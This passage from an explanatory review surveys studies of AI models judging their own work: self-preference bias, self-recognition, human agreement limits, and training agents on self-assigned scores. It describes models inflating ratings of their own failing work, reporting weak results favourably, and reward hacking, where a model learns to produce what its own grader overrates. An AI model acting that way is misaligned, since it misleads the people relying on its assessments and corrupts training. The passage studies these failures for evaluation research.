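Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair, so favouritism towards their own model family can't explain the models' errors. The models had trouble predicting which proposals experts would value. Similarly, an agent choosing between two of its own drafts may pick the worse one, even though favouring its own work can't sway the choice.

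On 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. When the proposals answered the same question, the models seem to have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it. An agent comparing its own drafts may make the same mistake, because the drafts all respond to the same request. For example, it might prefer a draft of the rent report that follows the charity's wording closely but rests on a weak explanation.

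*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also mixes self-assessment with the grading of other models, because some of the agents were built on the same model that graded their work. It studied whether personal agents improve when they can keep memories, procedures and corrections from earlier sessions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's score was within 0.25 of the average of two human scores on 68.8% of the samples, while the two people were within 0.25 of each other on 97.9%. The model agreed less often even though its comparison was slightly easier, since an average of two scores is steadier than either one alone.

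A model that prefers AI-written work isn't necessarily biased. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports on a Harvard working paper about reviews of unpublished research. An AI judge preferred the AI-written reviews to those by well-paid human experts in the large majority of cases, and so did former journal editors. Without the editors' judgements for comparison, the AI judge's preference could easily have looked like bias.

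Any favouritism models show toward their own family may also be small. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models with different trained characters scored the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own family only slightly.

### Ranking systems and rating single pieces

A judge that often misjudges single pieces may still be good at ranking the systems that produced them, because random errors cancel out in an average. Suppose every story by system A deserves a 7 and every story by system B deserves a 6.5. A judge gives each story the right score on average, but with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 points. If it scores n stories from each system, the probability that A has the higher average is:

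P = Φ(d / (σ × √(2/n)))

Here d is the true difference, 0.5, σ is the standard deviation, 2, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. With one story from each system, the judge ranks A first 57% of the time. With 100 stories from each, it does so 96% of the time, even though its individual scores are no more reliable. A developer could therefore use this judge to choose between two systems, but its score for a single story would not reliably show whether that story was good.

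Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias. If system B runs on the same model as the judge, and the judge adds a point to all of B's stories, B will seem to deserve a 7.5. With 100 stories from each system, the judge will now wrongly put B first 96% of the time, and adding more stories will raise that percentage.

Xue and colleagues compared each agent's scores with and without access to what it had saved earlier. With access, the overall score of agents running on GLM-5.1 rose from 0.52 to 0.71. If the judge inflated scores equally in both conditions, this bias cancelled out in the comparison, and random errors on individual runs largely averaged out.

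But a judge can get a ranking wrong even when it has plenty of work to assess. In Chen and colleagues' study, o1 scored 30 pieces of feedback from each teaching assistant and still ranked some of the assistants differently than the researchers did. Random errors would mostly have averaged out over 30 pieces, so the model probably applied different criteria for good feedback.

### How much people agree with each other

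People disagree about the quality of open-ended work, which limits how closely any assessor can match their judgements. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, from 2014 and 2021, in which the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. About half of the variation in scores was subjective. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected roughly half of the papers the first accepted.

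Those last two figures are compatible because conferences reject most papers. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and about half of its choices are also on the other's list, they disagree on about 25 papers. They agree on about 75%, but chance would give 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5%, so kappa is only about 0.33. An agent that reached the same kappa against one committee would match its decisions as well as the other committee does.

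One can estimate the limit for a choice between two options. Assume that one option really is better, that each person recognises it with probability p, and that people make their mistakes independently. Two people then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If people agree 68% of the time, p is 0.80, so an assessor that was always right would match one person's choice only 80% of the time. The table applies this calculation to the researchers' judgements of the safety proposals.

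| Judgements | Agreement between people | Best possible agreement with one person |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68% | 80% |
| Final pairs, at least two points apart | 77% | 87% |

A result of 60% would have been close to the best possible against the researchers' first impressions, but it is well below the best possible against the final pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. These limits are rough, particularly the last one, because Baig and colleagues compared carefully selected judgements with other researchers' scores that had not passed the same filters.

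The filters also make the test less like ordinary work, because Baig and colleagues removed the close calls, and an agent choosing between two drafts will face many of them. Some of the initial disagreement came from people misreading a proposal, which discussion could fix. In other cases, the researchers disagreed about whether a technique would work.

Scores have a similar limit. If two people's scores share a common component and have independent, equally large errors, an assessor that measures the common component perfectly will correlate with each person at the square root of the two people's correlation with each other. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which two people scored 50 replies by an AI tutor. Their scores correlated at only 0.15, which makes the limit about 0.39. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.27 on average. A model can thus agree with people more than they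 agree with each other, although with 50 replies this difference could be due to chance.

These calculations assume that people share a standard but sometimes make mistakes in applying it. Narayanan's experts and crowdworkers seem to have had different standards. If so, no assessor can match both groups, though an agent could still match one group, or one person, if it knew what they wanted. The charity therefore has to decide whether the score should predict the opinion of a housing economist, the director or the tenants who will read the report.

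Disagreement between people lowers correlations and kappas, but it doesn't explain why models' scores for their own work are too high on average. Random differences between people would make a model's scores too low about as often as too high. When a model overrates its own work and underrates work by people, as o1 did, the cause must lie partly in the model.

The table lists the main studies, beginning with those in which models judged their own work.

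| Study | Work judged | Who judged | Agreement with people | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Feedback for students | o1, on its own feedback and teaching assistants' | Kappa of 0.31 to 0.41 (0.55 to 0.58 between people) | Own too high, assistants' too low |
| Hong | Epoch AI's research tasks | Recent models, on their own and human work | Preferred their own work when human work was better | Favoured own |
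| Owen and Bye | New training methods | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reporting their own results | Implied success, but the best method reached 15% of the reference gain | Too favourable |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two AI research papers | Opus 4.8 agents, reviewing their own papers | Agents' reviews and human experts both rejected the papers | None in the verdicts, but the papers overclaimed |
| Xue and colleagues | Personal agents' work | A model, on runs by its own and other models | Within 0.25 on 68.8% of samples (97.9% between people) | Measure ignores direction |
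| Baig and colleagues | Research proposals by Opus 4.6 | Fable 5, from the same developer | 60% of pairs (77% between people) | No self-preference possible within a pair |
| Dolan | Peer reviews by AI and by experts | An AI judge | Judge and former editors both mostly preferred AI reviews | None apparent |

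## Why do models rate their own work more favourably?

There are four main explanations for why a model might favour its own work, as o1 did with its feedback for students, and each leads to a different prediction. The model's work may really be better, in which case neutral judges should prefer it too. The model may recognise its own style and favour it, in which case models that are better at identifying their own writing should show more favouritism. It may favour any familiar text, in which case it should favour equally familiar text from another model just as much. Or the work's place in the conversation may mark it as the model's own, in which case the score should change when researchers move the unchanged text elsewhere. All four could be true to some degree, so researchers have to control for some of them to test the others.

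### Recognising its own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), did much to popularise the recognition explanation. In the study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles. Each model then saw two summaries of the same article, its own and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, the models were asked which summary was better and which one they had written. They tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5% of the time.

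Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of which summaries were better, but they could show that the models' preferences conflicted. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summaries an average preference of 0.7 over Llama's, and Llama gave its own 0.6 over GPT-4's, the two figures would add up to 1.3. They would add up to 1 if the models agreed about quality. In the experiment, the total was above 1 for every pair of models. Either self-recognition or a difference in taste could cause this. If each model writes the kind of summary it likes, it will prefer its own even without recognising them.

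Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were more than 90% accurate, and the models that recognised their summaries better also preferred them more. But versions trained on unrelated properties, such as a summary's length or number of vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers took this to mean that the training hadn't distorted the result. It could also mean that any such training makes a model more confident when it chooses between two summaries, which would raise both scores together. The researchers say the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

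Later studies cast doubt on how well models recognise their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on a set of texts, each written by one of the ten. When asked whether a text was their own, most models rarely said yes, and most scored below the 90% baseline for accuracy. When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did about as well as chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models asked to pick out their own answer chose the one they thought was best. That would mean the models claimed an answer because they liked it, rather than favouring it because they recognised it as theirs.

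A model may process its own text differently even if it can't identify the author. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token as it reads. Each of five models had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. In a wider comparison, the effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. A drop of 0.4 nats reduces the effective number of candidates for the next token by about a third. But a model can find its own text more predictable without identifying the author, so this result fits the familiarity explanation equally well.

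### Preferring familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they find predictable. They first needed a measure of bias that allowed for quality. They took conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers, had one of those two models judge the same pair, and calculated:

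bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer the other answer)

When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed in 118 of 278 cases, or 42.5%. The difference between these two rates, 0.52, is its bias score, the highest of the eight models. Two others had a clear positive bias, and three had a slightly negative one. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 chose its own.

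This measure can exaggerate a strong model's bias, because people's votes contain mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs, and people choose the worse answer 10% of the time. People will vote against GPT-4 in 18% of pairs, and half of those votes will be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes against it, so its measured bias would be 0.49 even though it has no favouritism. The 10% error rate is invented and may be too high or too low, but a gap of 0.52 clearly isn't proof of strong favouritism.

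To test whether familiarity explains the bias, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity between them. Most of the six open models chose the more predictable answer more often, and four of them favoured it more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Models also had lower perplexity on their own answers, so a general preference for predictable text would lead them to favour their own work. However, the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, so they couldn't test this explanation on it directly. They suggested that GPT-4 may instead reward answers that follow its own policies, such as giving a caveat first.

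If models like familiar text regardless of who wrote it, they should share some preferences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the model descriptions, so Żatuchin could check whether a model liked its own more than could be explained by each writer's popularity and each judge's liking for model-written text. On products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time.

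Across all three sets, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The models' shared preference was far larger. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. The experiment had enough data to detect an extra preference of about 3.4 points in most cases, so a smaller one could have gone undetected. Żatuchin didn't measure perplexity, so the models may share a preference for polished prose for a reason unrelated to it.

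Żatuchin found a much larger extra preference, 14.8 points, in another experiment where models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. A passage by the same model tends to repeat claims the model would make anyway, so agreement with its content may matter as much as familiarity with its wording. The same could happen when an agent rereads its rent report, because it has already accepted the report's conclusions.

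Style seems to explain part of self-preference. According to Żatuchin's survey, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Either recognition or familiarity could explain this drop, because rewriting removes clues to the author and makes the wording less familiar.

### When the work really is better

When a model prefers its own answer to an open-ended task, it is hard to tell whether the model is biased or the answer is actually better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used tasks with known answers. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families answered mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks. Each model then compared its answers with those of seven other models, judging each pair in both orders.

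The models that did better on the tasks also preferred their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. Most of this preference was justified. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5 72B's own answer was the right one in 96.6% of the cases where the model preferred it.

But when Qwen2.5 72B's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it preferred its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, and it was more common in stronger models on these two tasks.

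Both results can be true of the same model because a strong model is seldom wrong when its opponent is right. Suppose a model has the only right answer on 96 problems and its opponent has the only right answer on 4. If the model prefers its own answer on 95 of the 96 and on 3 of the 4, then it is right 97% of the time when it prefers its own answer (95 of 98). But it also prefers its own answer in 75% of the cases where only its opponent is right. A user who asks this model to check its work will rarely be misled, but will seldom be warned when the model's answer is wrong.

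On creative tasks too, a model can appear to favour its own work when that work is better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models from the past year or so each choose 20 story elements, such as events and settings, from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. The list supplied all the wording, so the selections contained no trace of a model's writing style.

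Seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, the most of any model, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's strictness. They also left out two judges that gave almost everything the same two scores. After these changes, models favoured their own selections by an average of 0.003 points, which is effectively zero.

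Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against familiarity as an explanation. Each model had a recognisable pattern of choices, so its own selections should have seemed familiar, but it didn't favour them. Because the experiment had removed familiar wording, the result is stronger evidence about familiar ideas than about wording.

### Judging questions the model can't answer

A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may not know how to solve it, and could misjudge anybody's answer. Harmful self-preference might then have little to do with the self. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer to the same question from another model. The corrected measure is:

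excess self-preference = average of [p(own inferior answer) − p(another model's inferior answer)]

Each p is the probability that the judge prefers the inferior answer to the better one, which is the same in both cases. If the judge errs only because the question is hard, it should err equally often in both cases, and the excess should be zero. The table gives some of the results, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

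| Judge and task | Preference for own inferior answer | Preference for other models' inferior answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, multiple choice | 43.2% | 42.3% | 0.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |

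Over 37,448 comparisons, the correction removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. The average is this high partly because the correction removed more than 100% in some experiments, meaning that the judge favoured other models' inferior answers over its own. Where a significant bias remained, the correction removed about three quarters of the measured self-preference on average. The remaining quarter is probably a real preference of those judges for their own answers on those tasks.

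The result for GPT-4 is a problem for the recognition explanation because it comes from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiment. GPT-4 was much more likely to prefer a poor summary by another model than a poor one of its own. But Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5, not people, to decide which summaries were worse, so the comparison depends on GPT-5's judgement of quality.

Another model's inferior answer is also an imperfect substitute. If it is more obviously wrong, for instance, the judge will seem to favour itself. One check used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and another used only models of similar ability. Both gave similar results, though with more uncertainty. The excess therefore seems to come from more than the judge's particular mistaken belief, and the explanation or style of its answer probably matters too.

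### Choosing between equally good answers

Another way to remove differences in quality is to compare answers that are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models respond to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response out of 10. The researchers treated two responses as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

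Each of the 20 models then chose between its own response and an equally good one, once in each order. A choice counted only if the model picked the same response both times. The researchers compared this with how often it picked a particular response when other models had written both:

bias = share of pairs where it picks its own response − share of pairs where it picks a given response by another model

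| Model | Picks its own | Picks a given response by another model | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed no clear bias. In Kaddour and colleagues' small test on code, GPT favoured its own patches and Gemini didn't, which also suggests that self-preference varies from model to model.

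Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models often have a larger bias, but their results support this only when strength means skill at judging responses. They found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's own responses and its bias. They also tested whether each model could identify the better response when the difference in quality was large. The 13 models that did so at least 80% of the time had an average bias of 0.13, ignoring direction, compared with 0.08 for the other seven. However, five of the 13 were biased against their own work.

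Even that difference may come partly from the measure. A weak judge that always picks the first response never picks the same one in both orders, so it scores zero on both parts of the formula and appears unbiased. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, chose its own response in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and its bias was almost exactly zero.

The measure also can't distinguish favouritism from taste. A model that prefers and writes short answers will pick its own responses more often than other models' longer ones, even if it doesn't recognise them as its own. People also didn't always consider the pairs equal. Experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time, on a sample the researchers had deliberately made difficult.

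Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge choose the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The response that won at least three of the five won overall. The idea is that a familiar style can sway a single overall verdict more easily than five narrower ones.

This approach reduced bias by an average of 31.5% across four models that strongly preferred their own work. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The models remained about as good at spotting clearly better responses. Asking them to explain their reasoning before giving a single verdict didn't help consistently and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

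A rubric may not have the same effect. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that removing the rubric didn't weaken self-preference, and concluded that rubric design isn't an effective way to control it. The two findings are compatible because a judge with a rubric can still form one overall impression and let it affect every criterion, whereas Yang and colleagues' method makes the judge compare the two responses directly on each one.

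### Do the definitions explain the conflicts?

Some of these findings conflict because the researchers measured different things under the name of self-preference.

| Study | What counts as bias | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Wataoka and colleagues | Agreeing with people more often when they prefer the judge's own answer | Mistakes in people's votes |
| Chen and colleagues | Preferring one's own wrong answer to a right one | Not knowing how to answer the question |
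| Roytburg and colleagues | Doing so more often than with other models' inferior answers | A taste for one's own style |
| Yang and colleagues | Picking one's own response more often than another of equal quality | A taste for one's own style, or errors in the quality scores |

Much of the gap between Chen and colleagues' high rates and the small remainder in Roytburg and colleagues' study comes from how the two are defined. The 86% for Qwen2.5 72B includes every mathematics problem where the model favoured its own wrong answer, whatever the reason. The 20-point excess leaves out the share of such errors it would also have made when judging another model's answer. The starting figures also differ, because one study counted final verdicts and the other averaged the judge's probabilities.

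Studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces self-preference, partly because they measure it differently. Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and fell furthest in models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent reduction in excess self-preference, and it seemed to increase in the Qwen models. Reasoning can help a judge solve the problem, which reduces its errors about everyone's answers, but their corrected measure doesn't count that as a reduction in self-preference. They also only told ordinary models to reason step by step, so they didn't test the models that had improved most in Chen and colleagues' study.

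The direction of the bias can depend on how it is defined. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than other judges did. Yang and colleagues instead compared how each judge treated its own work with how it treated other work, and nearly half of their models favoured the other work. Suppose a model ranks its own answer third out of five, while the other judges rank it fourth. The model has overrated its answer by the first measure, but it still prefers two other models' answers to its own.

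Even with an agreed definition of bias, it is unclear whether stronger models are more biased. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the corrected excess on multiple-choice questions rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 points for the 72-billion-parameter one. Yang and colleagues found no such trend across their 20 models, which came from many more developers and answered open-ended requests. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points on multiple-choice questions but a negative bias on open-ended ones. It may overrate its own factual answers while preferring other models' prose. So a model's bias on one kind of task doesn't reliably predict its bias on another.

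### The work's place in the conversation

The experiments so far compared different pieces of work. Khullar and colleagues kept the work the same and changed where it appeared, so differences in quality or style can't explain a change in its ratings. In their code-correctness test, a model wrote patches for SWE-bench problems and rated how likely each was to be correct. It gave these ratings in the same turn as the patch, in a later turn and in a fresh context. The prompt described the levels of the rating scale, and hidden tests determined whether each patch worked.

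| Who wrote the patch | Fresh context | Later turn | Same turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that rated it | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Another model | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Based on the AUROCs, the model ranked a failing patch above a working one in about 1 of every 100 possible pairs when it rated them in a fresh context. This rose to about 8 in a later turn and 11 in the same turn.

Ratings rose most for failing patches, which changed how the patches ranked and made the ratings less useful. Ratings for working patches may have risen less partly because they were already near the top of the scale. A team that raised its pass mark to allow for the inflation would still accept more bad patches, or reject more good ones, than it would with ratings from a fresh context.

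The drop in AUROC is more informative than its level. Kaddour and colleagues found near-chance figures with harder coding tasks and newer models, so the fresh-context AUROC of 0.99 doesn't show that a fresh context generally makes a model a good judge of its code. The paper that reports the drop is also inconsistent about which model gave the ratings, which is Claude Sonnet 4 in the main text but GPT-5 in the corresponding figure's caption.

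When the researchers placed another model's patch in the conversation as if the judge had written it, the judge separated good patches from bad ones as well as it did in a fresh context. The judge did worse only when it had really written the patch and the patch also appeared as its own turn. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognise their own answers in some way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers a possible mechanism, in which a model checks whether a text matches what it had earlier intended to write.

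Telling the model who wrote the work had much less effect. In a related coding test, Khullar and colleagues presented the patch in a fresh context and either told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention the author. The average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

Other researchers have found a slightly larger effect from labels. Chae and colleagues repeated their story experiment with selections that each judge had rated about equally. They told the judge, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". The label "your own" raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, whether or not the judge had made the selection. That is about 7% of the scale's range, compared with about 5% for the half-point effect that Khullar and colleagues found on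 a ten-point scale. The difference looks larger because the researchers describe their results differently. Khullar and colleagues call their effect weak because moving the patch had a much larger one, while Chae and colleagues emphasise theirs because the preference disappeared without labels.

The effect of labels varies by model and criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own but didn't reliably lower its scores for the others, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the others. When the judges assessed research proposals, the label "your own" raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name on one set of news articles, but showed no clear change on the other. In the medical study, revealing the models' identities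 reduced self-preference by about 8%. Hiding the author's name therefore seems unlikely to remove most of the bias.

More reasoning didn't consistently reduce self-attribution bias either. Khullar and colleagues, again using the related test, varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before rating its code. The bias weakened in some cases, perhaps because a long stretch of reasoning separates the rating from the work.

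The charity's agent rated its report later in the same conversation, which is one of the two arrangements that inflated the ratings of failing patches. But Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges about a single patch. An agent that has read forty pages and revised ten of its own has a much longer conversation to draw on, including its reasons for each decision. Their experiment can't show whether that history would increase or reduce the inflation.

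## What happens when an agent is trained on its own scores?

An inflated score can mislead whoever reads it, and if developers use the score as a training reward, it also changes the model. The agent produces several pieces of work and scores each one. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it more likely to produce work like the pieces that scored well. The process repeats with the updated model.

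Suppose the housing charity's agent writes four versions of the rent report and scores them 9, 8, 8 and 7. Many training methods compare each score with the group's average, so the first version counts as +1 and the last as −1. Overrating all four by two points wouldn't change these differences, so it wouldn't affect training. But if the agent gives two extra points only to reports that sound confident, training will make its reports sound more confident, whether or not they explain the rents any better.

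The main risk comes from using one set of weights both to write and to grade. The average score can rise because the reports have improved, because the model has learned to write what it overrates, or because it has become a more lenient grader. The scores alone can't show which. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

### An early version of the loop

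In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B, an open model now long out of date, on its own scores. They first trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

The model then wrote four answers to each of several thousand new requests and scored each answer out of 5 three times. For each request, the researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

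Over two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The model also became slightly better at judging which of two answers people preferred, agreeing with them 78.7% of the time before the two rounds and 81.7% afterwards. But the grading examples based on human rankings had already raised this figure from 65.1%, so most of the improvement in its judgement came from those examples.

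The answers also more than doubled in average length, and judges often prefer longer answers. In blind comparisons on 50 requests, the researchers increasingly preferred the later versions, so the gain didn't just reflect GPT-4's preferences. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their loop. Their method did little for mathematics, and accuracy on school-level problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that such methods perform poorly on mathematics.

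### Scoring subtasks the agent invented

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to subtasks that have no answer key. In its method, SERA, a parent agent splits a task into subtasks and starts child agents to do them. The children run on the same model and can split their subtasks further. The environment can check whether the whole task succeeded, but it often can't check the subtasks that an agent made up.

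SERA scores these subtasks as follows:

1. Before a child starts, the parent writes a rubric for its subtask, with weights that add up to 1. The rubric can't change after that.
2. The child does the work.
3. Another instance of the same model decides whether the child completed the subtask. If not, the score is 0. If so, it scores each criterion from 0 to 1 and adds up the weighted scores, as with any weighted checklist.
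4. The total becomes the child's reward. The reward for the agent at the top is the environment's verdict on the whole task.

Fixing the rubric in advance stops the parent from choosing criteria that merely describe what the child produced. But the criteria can still be bad, so Lyu and colleagues also trained the model to write better rubrics. They didn't reward rubric writing with success on the whole task. The same weights write the rubrics and do the work, so both could have changed in ways that raised the scores without any improvement.

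Instead, they copied the environment at the point where the parent hands over a subtask, and ran eight attempts at that subtask. An outside check determined which attempts succeeded. A good rubric should give the successes higher scores than the failures, and the ranking loss measures how far it falls short:

loss = (1/|P|) × Σ max(0, δ − sᵢ + sⱼ)

P is the set of pairs in which attempt i had a better verified outcome than attempt j, sᵢ and sⱼ are their rubric scores, and δ is the margin by which sᵢ should exceed sⱼ. The reward for writing the rubric is the negative of the loss. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, there are no pairs to compare, and training skips the group.

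Suppose the charity's agent delegates its table of building permits. Its rubric weights having a row for every year at 0.6 and naming a source for each figure at 0.4. Attempt A has every row and correct figures, but sources for only half of them, so it scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Attempt B has every row and sources for three quarters of its figures, but the figures are wrong. It scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. When checked against the city's records, A passes and B fails. With a margin of 0.2, the loss is max(0, 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.9) = 0.3.

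A second rubric gives 0.5 for figures that match the city's records, 0.3 for the rows and 0.2 for the sources. A now scores 0.9 and B scores 0.45. The loss is max(0, 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.45) = 0, because A's lead of 0.45 is larger than the margin of 0.2. Training therefore makes rubrics like the second one more likely.

Lyu and colleagues tested SERA with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two text games. In TextCraft-Synth, agents look up recipes and craft items, and a program can check each subtask. The table shows average success on the whole task over three training runs. The first row is an earlier method, Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), which bases the reward for each subtask on the outside check.

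| Source of the subtask rewards | Average success |
|---|---|
| Outside pass-or-fail check (RAO) | 68.93% |
| One general rubric for all subtasks, written and scored by the agent's own model | 67.77% |
| A rubric for each subtask, written and scored by the agent's own model, no rubric training | 72.26% |
| An outside model writes the rubrics, the agent's own model scores | 71.41% |
| An outside model writes the rubrics and scores | 73.10% |
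| The agent's own model writes and scores, after rubric training | 74.84% |

Even without rubric training, the model's own rubrics did about as well as those of Kimi, a much larger outside model. After training, they did 1.7 points better than having Kimi write the rubrics and do the scoring, but repeated runs of either method varied by more than a point, so this lead could be due to chance. The 2.6-point gain from rubric training is somewhat less likely to be due to chance.

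The second game, TextWorld-Sync, gives clearer evidence. Agents cook several dishes in a shared kitchen, where one agent may need a knife that another is using. No program can check the subtasks the agents invent, so an outside language model supplied the pass-or-fail labels. With untrained rubrics, average success was 51.1%, slightly below RAO's 51.9%. Training the rubrics raised average success to 60.3%.

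A third reward, for splitting tasks well, raised it further, to 65.1%. When a whole task succeeds, this reward scores each delegation by the share of the smallest subtasks that it led to, so a delegation that led to four out of ten gets 0.4. Every delegation in a failed task gets 0. This reward made no clear difference on the crafting game, where the subtasks depend less on one another.

Lyu and colleagues argue that learning to judge subtasks makes the model better at solving them, because both skills use the same weights. Their other results only partly support this. When they trained rubric writing but still used the outside verdicts as the subtask rewards, success rose from 68.9% to 72.5% on the crafting game but fell from 51.9% to 45.6% on the cooking game. Much of SERA's gain may therefore come from better rewards rather than a general improvement in skill.

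The rubrics can't replace outside checks, because they are trained using those checks. SERA needs fewer checks than RAO: on the cooking game, it called the outside judge about 36,000 times, compared with RAO's 148,000. But its training took nearly twice as long, partly because of the extra attempts at each subtask.

The accuracy of the scores also matters more in SERA than in the rent-report example, because inflation doesn't cancel out. SERA compares a subtask's score with the verified results of seven other attempts at the whole task. If three of those seven succeeded, the baseline is 3/7, or 0.43. A subtask with a self-assigned score of 0.8 then counts as +0.37, even if the attempt it belongs to failed. If the work deserved 0.3, training would reinforce work that it should have discouraged.

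In another version, Lyu and colleagues also rewarded rubrics for spreading out the scores of different attempts, which requires no outside labels. Average success on the crafting game fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. This reward can't distinguish a good rubric from a backwards one, because a rubric that gives successes 0.9 and failures 0.1 spreads the scores as much as one that does the reverse.

The model could also use its rubrics after training. On the cooking game, it made two attempts at each step and kept the one it scored higher, which raised average success from 65.1% to 67.5%. When a newer outside model chose instead, average success was 67.3%. Choosing between two attempts this way hadn't helped before SERA training. The evidence is limited to one small model and two artificial games, in which the environment could always check the final result.

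### A critic that also learns from checkable tasks

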